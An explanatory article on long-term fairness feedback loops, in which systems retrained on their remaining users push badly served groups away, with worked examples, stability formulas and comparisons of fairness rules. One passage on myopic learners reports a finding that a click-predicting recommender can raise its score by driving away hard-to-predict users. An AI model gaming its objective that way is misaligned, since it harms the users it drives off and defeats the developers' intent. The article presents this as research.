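# Long-term fairness feedback loops in learning systems that shape their own users

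## How a system comes to choose its own users

Companies retrain speech recognizers, recommender systems and chatbots on records of past use, then release the new version to the same public. A long-term fairness feedback loop can arise when such a system serves one group worse than others. When this happens, members of that group leave, the next version learns from data that includes fewer of them, and the service gets even worse for those who stayed. A group here means users who share a demographic trait or a dialect, whether or not the system records who belongs to it.

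The usual example is a speech recognizer that makes more mistakes on a minority accent. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) opens with this example and is the source of much of the subject's vocabulary.

### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical example, a speech recognizer has 900 users with the majority accent and 100 with a minority accent, who all talk to it equally often. It gets 5% of words wrong for the first group and 15% for the second. Loss measures how badly the system serves one request, in this case the share of words it gets wrong. Risk is the average loss over a group or over all users. The two groups' risks are therefore 5% and 15%, and the overall risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15%, or 6%. The overall risk is close to the majority's because the minority supplies only a tenth of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues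 use the term "representation disparity" for good average performance combined with poor performance for a small group.

Developers commonly choose the model with the lowest average loss over their current users, a method called empirical risk minimization. Suppose a second candidate model gets 4% of words wrong for the majority and 25% for the minority. Its overall risk is 6.1%, which is higher than the first model's, so the developer keeps the first.

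Now suppose some users give up and nobody new joins. The retention rate, the share of a group's users who remain from one round to the next, is 95% for the majority and 80% for the minority. The developer retrains on the speech of the users who remain.

| | Majority users | Minority users | Average error, first model | Average error, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before departures | 900 | 100 | 6.0% | 6.1% |
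| After departures | 855 | 80 | 5.9% | 5.8% |

Average-loss training now selects the second model. The minority's error rate rises from 15% to 25%, which gives more of its speakers a reason to leave, while the company's overall error rate falls from 6.0% to 5.8%. This growth in representation disparity as badly served users leave is called disparity amplification, and it can happen without anyone at the company disliking the minority accent or even knowing that it exists.

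Real training searches a vast number of candidate models instead of two, but group shares still act as weights. The example depends on a trade-off between the groups. If a third model had scored 4% and 10%, average-loss training would have chosen it in both rounds.

### Which links have evidence behind them

There is plenty of evidence for the first link, unequal service. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognizers on about 26,000 recordings of US speakers reading from the same set of prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine. The most accurate model got 4.73% of words wrong overall, but 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for White speakers. Commercial products show a similar pattern. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports that recognizers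 from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM had average error rates of 20% for African American speakers, 23% for ChicanX speakers and 15% for Caucasian American speakers.

Guessing which groups do badly is risky, though. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examines Fair-Speech, the dataset behind the nine-model ethnicity figures, and finds that several groups of non-native English speakers have lower-than-average error rates. A wider gap also doesn't prove that anyone has left. Ginjala and colleagues found that the large version of the recognizer Whisper got 19.0% of words wrong on Indian-accented speech, against 13.2% for the medium version. The larger model inserted words that nobody had spoken.

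Evidence for the second link, departure, is thinner. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented US dialects at four sites. Of these, 49.8% said they stop using the technology when recognition fails, from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where most respondents were Native American. The survey had no comparison group of mainstream-dialect speakers. All respondents reported regularly using voice technology, so "stop using" may often mean giving up on one request or device, and the survey missed people who had quit for good.

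Users may also adapt to a system's failures instead of leaving. In the same survey, 82.8% of respondents said they repeat themselves when the system fails. This can raise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time or replies that a company uses as a measure of success, because three failed attempts at a command count as more use than one success. In Atlanta, 58.1% said they change the way they speak. Someone who puts on a mainstream accent for the machine remains a user, but the recordings no longer contain the accent that the system handles badly, so a group's useful data can shrink even if none of its members leave.

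In the speech example, the last two links (less data, then a worse retrained model) rest on argument. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses Amazon's Alexa and Google Home to illustrate the whole loop. It cites a press report for the accent gap and, for the later steps, Hashimoto and colleagues, who describe amplification as a possibility in deployed systems. Less use also need not mean less data, because a company could ask people for recordings. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% of respondents said they would give voice samples to improve recognition.

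### Learners that do not look ahead

Average-loss training treats the current users as fixed. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and observing the results, can in principle take later users into account. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show or say in each situation. After each action, the system receives a reward, a number that might represent a click or a correct transcription, and training looks for the policy with the highest total reward.

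The designer decides how far ahead that total reaches by setting the horizon, which is the number of steps that count, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward. The total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) associate low values of γ with short-sighted behaviour. A user who stays indefinitely and yields one unit of reward per round is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. That is 100 units at γ = 0.99, 10 units at γ = 0.9, and one unit at γ = 0, where losing the user after the current round would not reduce the total.

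A myopic learner optimizes results for its present users and ignores how its choices change who its later users are. Setting the discount factor γ to zero is meant to make a learner myopic, and training on average loss is myopic in the same sense, although it has no discount factor. Taking later users into account does not guarantee fairness either. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by driving users away if other users are easier to predict.

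### Five places where decisions feed back

Users leaving is only one way a system's output can affect its later input. Pagan and colleagues classify these feedback loops by treating automated decision-making as a sequence of steps. A person arrives from the wider population with certain characteristics. The system observes some features of that person, a model makes a prediction, and a decision follows. Later the outcome becomes visible and may join the training data. A feedback loop exists when the decision alters one of the other steps, and the classification distinguishes five types of loop by which step is altered.

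| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which people arrive | A group with low college admission rates stops applying |
| Individual | What the person is like | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system observes about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Whose results enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only by people who got loans |
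| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

The accent example belongs in the first row. Of the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, three dealt with the sampling loop, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which repeats the classification with an updated table, still lists three. The model loop is the most similar to it, since both leave a group short of data. But a lender in a model loop can collect more data by approving a few extra applicants from a group it knows little about, whereas a speech company in a sampling loop cannot learn from the requests of someone who has stopped making them.

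Feedback loops can coexist, and they are not always harmful. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a platform initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the feature loop removed the error as new clicks came in.

Their simulation of the sampling loop had the opposite result. It had 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, and one item to recommend. Users stayed if they received the recommendation; otherwise they left and newcomers replaced them. The second group was less interested in the item on average, and after 10,000 steps it had shrunk from 504 users to 89, where it remained. Pagan and colleagues take the final mix of users to be a stable fixed point, meaning that retraining leaves it unchanged and small disturbances to it die out.

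Much of that collapse comes from the simulation's assumption that people join platforms where others like them already are. It draws each newcomer from a group with probability equal to the group's current share. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, repeat the simulation with a smaller difference, a 50% chance of a recommendation in one group against 40% in the other, and again one group dwindles. If half the newcomers came from each group instead, and the recommendation chances stayed fixed, the groups would lose 50% and 60% of their members per round and gain equal numbers. Their sizes would settle at a ratio of 6 to 5, and neither group would disappear. A modest difference in retention empties out a group only if something compounds it, such as newcomers who follow the existing mix or a model that gets worse for the group as it shrinks.

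### Different users, or the same users with different wants

A change in who uses a system can look just like a change in what its users want. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that a system's outputs cause in its own inputs, including its user base. They distinguish two kinds. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which changes its user base (covariate shift). Exposure to a false story may also make it more believable to readers who stay, which changes what they click on later (concept shift).

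Suppose half of a site's 100 readers like inflammatory stories. If 25 of the others leave, the share who like them rises to two thirds. If everyone stays and 17 of the others come to like them, the share also rises to about two thirds. Following the same people over time would distinguish the two cases, but monthly click totals would not. De Pasquale and colleagues model the second case, with each recommendation pulling a reader's opinion part of the way toward itself. Readers whose opinions differ slightly at first end up at opposite extremes, and nobody leaves. The model is relevant to polarization, but evidence that recommendations change opinions does not support the loop in the accent example, which is about users leaving.

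### Fairness at one moment and fairness over time

Ekstrand, Das and colleagues argue in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2022) that typical offline evaluations, which treat all of a system's results as if they appeared at the same time, are not enough for a system that keeps learning from user responses. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish instantaneous fairness, which must hold at every recommendation, from fairness over time, which must hold across a longer window. A correction that equalizes service today does not stop the feedback, which can bring the gap back. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models selection with limited places over many generations and shows disparities emerging between groups that started out equal, even when the selection rules are fair at each step.

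Departures also distort fairness measurements taken at a single point in time. Suppose half of a minority group suffers 10% errors and the other half 30%, for a group average of 20%. If the worse-served half leaves, the group's measured average falls to 10%. The measured gap between groups narrows even though no one's service has improved. To detect this, an evaluator needs the participation rate (the share of a group's potential users who use the system at a given time), which has halved in this example. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a decision-maker sees outcomes for only some people and may therefore measure a disparity that differs from the true one.

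Researchers began to connect these questions around 2018. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024, updated 2025), traces the earliest work to hiring in stages, where an unfair shortlist limits how fair the final decision can be. In 2018, Ensign and colleagues described how extra police patrols in an area produce more recorded incidents there, which then justify more patrols. Liu and colleagues showed that common fairness rules for lending could raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average credit score after one round. In the same year, Hashimoto and colleagues also accounted for users who stop using a system. To address this, they used distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. This protects badly served groups without needing to know who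 belongs to them.

"Long-term fairness" has since come to mean many things. Gohar and colleagues list four problem settings: environments that respond to decisions over many rounds, effects that appear only after a delay, predictions that influence what they predict, and data that drift for any reason. Definitions of fairness vary as much. Some compare how much effort members of different groups need to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Others add up each group's benefits over many rounds, or forbid favouring a less qualified candidate over a better qualified one. Under causal definitions, a sequence of decisions is fair if it eventually makes people's underlying qualifications independent of their group. None of these definitions depends on whether a group's members are still using the system.

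The survey classifies the paper by Hashimoto and colleagues among works in which decisions have no effect on the environment, although in their model each group's size depends on the losses it suffered in the previous round. It notes that relatively few works on recommender systems address long-term fairness for users, and it describes only one, a simulation of connection recommendations on social networks. Its other main cases are lenders, employers and police forces, which decide whom to select or where to look, whereas the user of a speech recognizer can stop using it.

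## How average-loss training turns a small gap into a large one

The speech example above used hand-picked retention rates and let the developer choose between only two models. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced both with rules. In their model, a group's retention depends on how well the current system serves it, and the next system depends on who stayed. These rules let us calculate when a small gap between groups closes by itself and when it grows.

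### One round of the model

Every user belongs to one of K groups, and the company does not know which. In each round, some users leave and newcomers join. If group k has Nₖ users and its risk is Rₖ, its expected size in the next round is

Nₖ(next) = Nₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

The retention function ν gives the share of a group's users who stay, which falls smoothly as the group's risk rises. The number of newcomers, bₖ, is the same in every round. For example, if ν(R) = 1 − R, a group of 100 users with a 15% error rate and 20 newcomers has 85 + 20 = 105 users in the next round. Finally, the company refits its model to minimize average loss over its current users.

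The size formula for one group doesn't mention any other group. Groups affect each other only through the refitting step.

### When equal treatment lasts

At a fixed point of this process, arrivals balance departures in every group, so the company's model stays the same. User numbers always fluctuate a little, so it also matters whether the fixed point is stable.

Suppose two groups have the same size and the same risk, and one gains a few extra users by chance. Turnover shrinks this gap, because some of the extra users leave while both groups receive the same number of newcomers. Retraining widens it, because the new model moves slightly toward what the larger group needs, so fewer of that group's members leave and more of the smaller group's members do. Equal treatment is unstable if retraining adds more to the gap than turnover removes.

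Hashimoto and colleagues turn this into a formula for K groups of equal size and equal risk R. For a model with one adjustable number θ, equal treatment is unstable if

(g₁² + … + g_K²) / H > K × (1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

On the left, gₖ is the slope of group k's risk, or how fast that risk changes with θ. H is the curvature of the average risk, which is large when moving θ away from its best value raises the average risk sharply. The left side is large when lowering different groups' risks requires moving θ in different directions and H is small enough for θ to shift easily. On the right, 1 − ν(R) is the share of users who leave each round, and |ν′(R)| is how quickly that share rises with risk. For models with many parameters, the left side becomes the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the same slopes and curvatures.

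The formula assumes a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally don't have such a loss, so for them the formula helps explain the mechanism, but a company couldn't use it as a test.

### Two groups that want opposite answers

The simplest example in the paper is a model that gives every user the same number. One group of users wants −1, the other wants +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the model's number and the one they want. Training on average loss makes the model output the average of the numbers users want. If the groups are the same size, that average is 0, and every user has a loss of 1.

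Suppose a fraction exp(−loss) of users stays each round, which is 36.8% when the loss is 1, and 100 new users join each group. Equal treatment with a loss of 1 for both groups is then a fixed point, with about 158 users in each group: 58 who stayed and 100 who just joined.

It is not stable. The slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so the left side of the formula is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, which exceeds the right side, 2 × 0.632 / 0.368, or about 3.4. If one group is ahead by 10 users, turnover alone would cut its lead to 3.7, but retraining adds 7.4, for a new lead of about 11. The gap grows by about 10% per round at first and doubles in about seven rounds.

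The table starts with one group 10% above its balanced size and the other 10% below.

| Rounds | Users who want −1 | Users who want +1 | Model's answer | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 142 | −0.10 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 178 | 142 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 190 | 137 | −0.16 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 217 | 128 | −0.26 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 0.93 |
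| 20 | 371 | 112 | −0.54 | 0.21 | 2.36 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 795 | 105 | −0.77 | 0.05 | 3.12 | 0.41 |

In the first round, the larger group keeps 45% of its users and the smaller group keeps 30%, but newcomers make up for the smaller group's departures, so its size barely changes. By round 30, the smaller group's share of users has fallen from 45% to 12%, and the model's loss on that group has more than doubled. As in the speech example, the average loss falls over the same period, here by more than half. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019), which redraws the process as a causal diagram, notes the same effect.

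The smaller group never disappears in this example, since 100 newcomers arrive every round. It levels off at about 102 users, nearly all of whom have just joined and are about to leave. The larger group grows by almost 100 users per round without limit, because its loss is near zero and hardly anyone leaves. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the only other fixed points are the two unfair ones, where the model returns one group's answer. With steady arrivals, the model keeps approaching one of these points but never reaches it.

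Unlimited growth is unrealistic, so suppose that a further 5% of users leave each round for unrelated reasons. The groups then settle at a stable but very unfair fixed point of about 1,550 and 103 users, where the smaller group's loss is about 3.5. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) find the same problem in a broader class of models whose predictions change the data. Retraining these models can settle on a stable solution with severe polarization and large differences in loss between groups.

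Equal treatment can be more stable when users are quicker to leave. If retention is exp(−2 × loss), only 14% of users stay each round at the balanced point. Most users are then newcomers, who join the two groups in equal numbers, so a small gap shrinks by about a third per round. But a large gap can still grow. If the groups start with 900 and 100 users, the larger one keeps growing.

### Why absolute error is worse

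Squared error at least produces a compromise that shifts gradually as the groups change in size. If loss is instead the plain distance between the model's answer and the one a user wants, the median answer minimizes average loss, so as soon as one group has a majority, the best answer is the one that group wants. When the groups are equal, every answer from −1 to +1 has the same average loss, but if 159 users want −1 and 158 want +1, the best answer is exactly −1.

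The larger group now has a loss of 0 and keeps all its users, while the smaller group has a loss of 2 and keeps 14%. After newcomers arrive, the groups have 259 and 121 users. The larger group's lead has grown from one user to 138 in one round, whereas under squared error it would have grown to about 1.1. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that no retention function can make equal treatment stable in this case. In their simulation of three groups at the corners of a triangle, the only stable outcomes have one group dominating the other two.

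### A classifier that abandons one of two equal groups

In these examples, no single answer could satisfy both groups. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a task where one model could serve both groups well, and average-loss training found that model at first.

The task is to sort points on a plane into two classes by drawing a straight line. One group's points lie on the left and the other's on the right. A horizontal line is accurate for both groups. Each group also has a slightly better line of its own, but that line is right only 50% of the time for the other group. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 newcomers per round, and users leave in proportion to the error rate.

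At first, the classifier is similarly accurate for both groups, and its accuracy is high. Then random variation leaves one group with slightly fewer users, and the next classifier favors the other group. In one run by Hashimoto and colleagues, the shrinking group supplied almost no data after 500 rounds. In most of their ten runs, accuracy for the losing group dropped rapidly after about round 300, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept it at about 80% on the same task.

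"Almost no data" must refer to the group's share of the data. At a 50% error rate, a group that gains 1,000 newcomers per round settles at 2,000 users, more than it started with. This is negligible only compared with the other group, which would reach 100,000 users at a 1% error rate. A company that watched for falling user numbers could therefore miss the problem.

The model also does not specify how long a round lasts. Three hundred rounds take less than a year if a company retrains daily but 25 years if it retrains monthly, which is long enough for users' habits and the technology to change a great deal. The simulation shows that retraining can turn chance differences into abandonment if users leave as assumed, but not how fast this happens in a real product.

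### Why the average favours one group

The same tendency appears without a specific retention function. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, assume only that groups with higher accuracy gain share from groups with lower accuracy. They prove that if the company always deploys the most accurate model for its current users, every stable outcome has exactly one surviving group, though unstable mixed outcomes can exist.

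A graph illustrates the proof for two groups. Each model's overall accuracy, plotted against the first group's share of users, is a straight line because it is a weighted average of the model's accuracy on the two groups. Retraining picks the model with the highest line at the current mix of users, so accuracy after retraining follows the upper edge of the lines. This edge never bulges upward in the middle, so its peaks are at the ends, where only one group is left. As users move toward better service, the mix moves uphill along the edge.

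This result assumes that no users arrive from outside, so a group can die out completely. It also assumes perfect training, which real companies don't achieve. Saig and Rosenfeld show that common shortcuts, such as training on an easier substitute for accuracy or memorizing noisy data, can make a mixed population stable.

Two experiments tested this by training image classifiers on various mixes of two groups and then simulating how users would move. In the first, one group had ordinary photographs and the other had mirror images of them. Accuracy was 93.5% with both groups present and 92.6% with only one, yet the mixed state was unstable. The second used handwritten digits, mostly even for one group and mostly odd for the other, and a fifth of the labels on each group's common digits were wrong. The groups coexisted stably at 80.4% accuracy, because each gained from the other's cleaner examples.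 So groups that benefit from each other's data may still fail to coexist stably, and whether they do depends on details of the training.

### What the result depends on

Conflicting needs are essential. If the same θ is best for every group, all the slopes in the stability formula are zero and equal treatment is always stable. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, calculate how much conflict is too much in a model of a recommender with a mainstream and a niche audience. The recommender has to work out each user's audience from that user's features. If the two audiences look sufficiently different, both stay. If they look alike, there is a threshold for the mainstream share, above which the system heads toward losing the niche audience. When both audiences visit equally often, this threshold is 1/(1 + c), where c measures how much the typical niche user resembles the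 typical mainstream user. At c = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, and at c = 0.9 it is about 53%. (The value of c itself shifts somewhat as the mix changes.)

Hashimoto and colleagues assume that any increase in loss drives some users away, and *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) analyses a similar departure rule. In the model by Shashidhar and colleagues, however, a group's visits decline only if the recommender gets more than half of that group's cases wrong. Unequal service alone therefore does not start the loop in their model. An audience served correctly 60% of the time would return more and more often, even if the other audience were served correctly 90% of the time.

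Some data support the idea that badly served users leave. Shashidhar and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon Music, report a high correlation between departures and poorly matched recommendations on a large commercial music platform, and their model fits logs of about 410 million interactions there. This supports a link between poor service and departure for groups defined by taste, but it doesn't establish that poor recommendations caused the departures or that the same link holds for demographic groups.

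The two-group example assumes a single model. If one company's model output −1 and a rival's output +1, every user could have a loss of zero. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies several learners that each retrain on their own users, while users shift toward whichever learner serves them better. Apart from some fragile exceptions, each group uses a single learner in any stable outcome, and the total risk over all users never rises during the process.

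A small group can still do badly when there are fewer learners than groups, because it may have to share a model built for another group. When Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and kept adding learners, total risk fell, but risk rose for some groups.

### Larger models and personal ones

A company might hope to avoid the conflict with a larger model. Whether this works depends on what limits the current one.

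One possible limit is capacity, meaning how many different patterns a model can store. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) measured this for language models in 774 training runs covering more than 400 languages. Adding languages made a model of fixed size worse at each one, but the penalty was mild and shrank as models grew. The paper estimates that a model can serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much training data in total. That is about a third less data per language, because training on one language partly helps with others. These estimates assume equal amounts of data for every language, but a shrinking group of users supplies less and less data.

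Results on less evenly balanced data are also fairly encouraging. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and text models of many sizes to minimize average loss. Increasing model size never hurt the worst-served group and sometimes helped it.

The other possible limit is information. In the −1/+1 example, the model receives no input that distinguishes the groups, so even an enormous model would have to give everyone the same answer. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studies this worst case, in which both groups have the same kinds of input but need different outputs. When the task was to predict a number, larger models reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. When the task was to choose between two classes, larger models increased the minority's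 error if the two groups' correct rules conflicted strongly. Maity and colleagues warn against treating larger models as a remedy, since the minority's error generally stays large. Unlike the group differences in their study, accents are audible in the recording, so a large speech recognizer has at least a chance of telling its groups apart.

If a model can tell the groups apart only some of the time, the smaller group is harmed less, but the balance between the groups is still unstable. Suppose the model in the −1/+1 example recognizes a user's group on 90% of requests and answers those perfectly, but has to give one shared answer on the rest. At the balanced point, each group now has about 1,050 users and a loss of 0.1. A small gap still grows by about 9% per round, because few users leave, so newcomers are a small share of the total and do little to restore the balance. But the smaller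 group's loss can never exceed 0.4, compared with 4 before, and its size levels off at about 300 users instead of 102.

If the model always recognizes the group, or the company trains a separate model for each, the conflict disappears. What remains is the amount of data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, approximate a group's risk as

σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the number from everyone, and δ is error that no amount of data removes. The other symbols are constants estimated from experiments. With separate models the middle term drops out, and a group's risk depends only on its own data.

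A feedback loop remains under separate training, since a group that loses users also loses data, but the gap between groups stops growing. Suppose that each group's loss is 10/√n_g and retention is again exp(−loss). A group with 100 newcomers per round settles at about 196 users and a loss of 0.71, while a group with 50 newcomers settles at about 72 users and a loss of 1.18. The loop therefore turns a twofold difference in arrivals into a 2.7-fold difference in users. Either group would recover if it suddenly lost half its users. The smaller group's remaining disadvantage comes from having too little data of its own, and separate training makes this worse because its model can't learn from anything useful in the larger group's data.

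## Why users leave, and where they go

In the −1/+1 example, people leave because the system makes errors on their requests. That suits a speech recognizer, but a loan applicant may care only about being turned down. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, by Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, varies the reason for leaving and examines whether common fairness rules then stop groups from shrinking.

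The model has two groups, A and B, and the company knows which group each user belongs to. Group sizes follow Hashimoto and colleagues' formula, except that the retention rate can now depend on anything about how the system treats the group. Each round, the company still minimizes average loss over its current users, subject to a fairness rule if it has adopted one.

### When a shrinking group keeps shrinking

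The main theorem requires what the paper calls a monotonicity condition. The condition compares two mixes of users, the second with a larger share of group A, when the company makes its best decisions for each mix. It holds if group A's retention rate is strictly higher in the second mix and group B's is strictly lower. Under this condition, a group that gains share gets better treatment, at the other group's expense.

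Suppose group A starts with the lower retention rate. According to the theorem, group A's share of users then falls in every round. Its retention rate keeps falling too, while group B's keeps rising. If the two rates start out equal, the mix never changes. The theorem requires that:

- the groups start in the same ratio as their newcomers;
- both groups grow in the first round, which always happens if the system starts nearly empty;
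- the monotonicity condition holds between each round and the next.

The starting ratio matters because newcomers can hide the trend. Suppose group A starts with no users and group B starts with 10. Each gains 100 newcomers per round, and group A keeps 50% of its existing users each round while group B keeps 95%. Group A's share jumps from 0 to 48% in the first round, then drops to 42% in the second.

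Zhang and colleagues also show that the monotonicity condition holds if users leave because of the same loss that the company minimizes, any change in the mix of groups changes both groups' losses, and the people in each group stay alike over time. If group A's share rose and the company's new choice made group A worse off, that choice would have to make group B better off, or the company would not have picked it. But then it would have been an even better choice earlier, when group B had more weight, so the company would already have picked it.

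A steady decline need not end in disappearance, although the paper warns that it can. In the long run, the ratio of A to B is

(newcomers to A / newcomers to B) × (B's departure rate / A's departure rate)

If groups A and B gain equal numbers of newcomers each round and lose 20% and 2% of their users respectively, their sizes settle at a ratio of 1 to 10. With constant arrivals, group A's share reaches zero only if group B stops losing users.

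### Four fairness rules

The company in this model accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, and it can set a different threshold for each group. An error means accepting an unqualified person or rejecting a qualified one. Zhang and colleagues compare four rules:

- One threshold: both groups face the same cut-off score.
- Equal opportunity: unqualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. (Many other papers apply this rule to qualified people instead.)
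- Statistical parity: the system accepts the same share of each group.
- Equal loss: the error rate is the same in both groups.

In their main simulation, scores follow bell curves. Unqualified members of group A average 4 points and qualified members 20, while the averages in group B are 8 and 27. Qualified members make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Scores separate qualified from unqualified members more cleanly in group B, so its members are easier to judge. Each user's chance of leaving equals their group's error rate. The table gives the long-run results from these settings if both groups start at 50% and have equal numbers of newcomers. The first row, with no fairness rule, is added for comparison.

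| Rule | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Group A's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, separate thresholds | 6.9% | 1.4% | 17% |
| One threshold | 12% | 1.5% | 11% |
| Equal opportunity | 11% | 1.7% | 13% |
| Statistical parity | 21% | 1.4% | 6% |
| Equal loss | 6.9% | 6.9% | 50% |

Three of the four rules leave group A with a smaller share than it would have with no rule. Statistical parity does the most damage because, as group B comes to dominate, the shared acceptance rate settles near 40%, which suits group B but means rejecting about a third of group A's qualified members. In the paper's own simulations, these three rules also produced a system that was mostly group B, even in some cases where group A had more newcomers.

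Requiring equal loss breaks the feedback loop. If both groups must have the same error rate, that rate is also the overall average, whatever the mix of users, so the mix no longer affects what the company chooses.

But in this example, equal loss hurts group B without helping group A. Group A's error rate is no lower than it would be with separate thresholds and no rule, so the company can equalize the rates only by making more mistakes on group B. With 10,000 newcomers per group per round, group A levels off at about 145,000 users either way, while equal loss cuts group B from about 700,000 to 145,000, so group A's share recovers only because group B shrinks.

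*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) finds a similar problem in selection decisions, where a rule that penalizes gaps between groups may lead a decision-maker to accept fewer people from the better-off group. If the rule instead gives weight to the worst-off group's outcome, neither group's acceptance rate falls.

### Equalizing the wrong thing

Equal loss preserves the groups' shares here only because errors are what drive people away. Suppose that rejection drives them away instead. Statistical parity would then keep group A at 50%, since both groups would face the same rejection rate. Equal loss would fail, because it accepts about 60% of group A and either 47% or 33% of group B. (Two different thresholds give group B the required error rate, one too lenient and one too strict.)

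People may also compare themselves with others in their own group. Zhang and colleagues consider users who stay if acceptances go to qualified people and not to unqualified ones. Their score for each group is the share who are qualified and accepted minus the share who are unqualified and accepted, which equals the share who are qualified minus the error rate. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, a 5% error rate in both groups would give scores of 55% and 35%, so members of group A would have more reason to stay even though the error rates are equal.

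In another of their simulations, people left because of the kind of error that equal opportunity equalizes, and that rule preserved the groups' shares better than the others did. In yet another, qualified people responded to errors made about qualified people, and unqualified people to errors made about unqualified people, and none of the four rules could keep the shares steady.

A mismatched rule may do more harm if people change in response to it. Suppose qualified people work to raise their scores as the threshold rises. Fewer of them then remain near the threshold, so the company loses less by raising it again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can speed up a group's decline, provided that scores change slowly compared with decisions. In a separate simulation, the company had to learn its thresholds from the users who remained. Group A's decline became steeper under all three mismatched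 rules, because the company had too few examples from group A to judge its members well. This supports the link from lost users to worse service, though only in simulation.

They also trained income classifiers on Adult, a census dataset, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. The data are real but contain no record of anyone leaving a service, so the departures again came from the formula.

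*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a lending simulator. Its version of equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among creditworthy men and women. The lender met this requirement early, and after that it made decisions as if profit were its only goal. Women gradually stopped applying, and between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. When the lender was instead penalized for the gap in average wealth between men and women, nearly everyone got a loan and the lender kept two thirds of the maximum profit. In the simulator, whether people apply depends on their wealth and past approvals, and equal opportunity equalizes neither. This behaviour is an assumption of the simulator, so the result doesn't show how real borrowers would respond.

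### What real users respond to

Some direct evidence comes from dating apps, where a match means two people liked each other. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) plot matches against departures on a large dating platform. Men and women with few matches were much more likely to leave within the next month, and the first few matches made the most difference.

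Giving people exposure in proportion to their popularity would keep them on the platform only if unpopular users needed less exposure to stay, and Kishimoto and colleagues see no reason to expect that. They propose ranking profiles by how much each recommendation would raise the chance that either person stays. This approach directly targets the company's goal of keeping users, but it would do little for those who are likely to leave whatever they are shown.

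These data support the link between poor service and users leaving, though people with few matches may differ in other ways. They do not show that one demographic group shrank, or that a model got worse because it did.

Users may also judge a service against what they expected from it. In a user study, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), participants learned how well a model could do on each group separately, and appeared to use this as a reference point when judging a model trained on both groups together. They did not automatically consider equal error rates fair. If real users think this way, members of group B in the example above might resent an error rate of 6.9%, even though it matches group A's, because 1.4% was possible. But the study measured opinions, and people who call a system unfair may keep using it.

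### Working out a rule from users' behaviour

A company that knows how its users respond can work backwards to a suitable rule. In the method Zhang and colleagues propose, the company first finds every pair of decisions, one per group, that leads to stable group sizes. It then selects the pairs for which the long-run ratio of the groups is closest to the ratio of their potential newcomers.

For example, suppose bad service also puts off newcomers. A group's long-run size is then

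potential newcomers × share who join / share of users who leave each round

To preserve the ratio, the joining rate divided by the departure rate must be the same for both groups. If 90% of potential newcomers join group A and 10% of its users leave each round, the result is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If only 60% join group B, its departure rate must be 0.6 / 9, or about 6.7%. The four standard rules would produce this combination only by accident.

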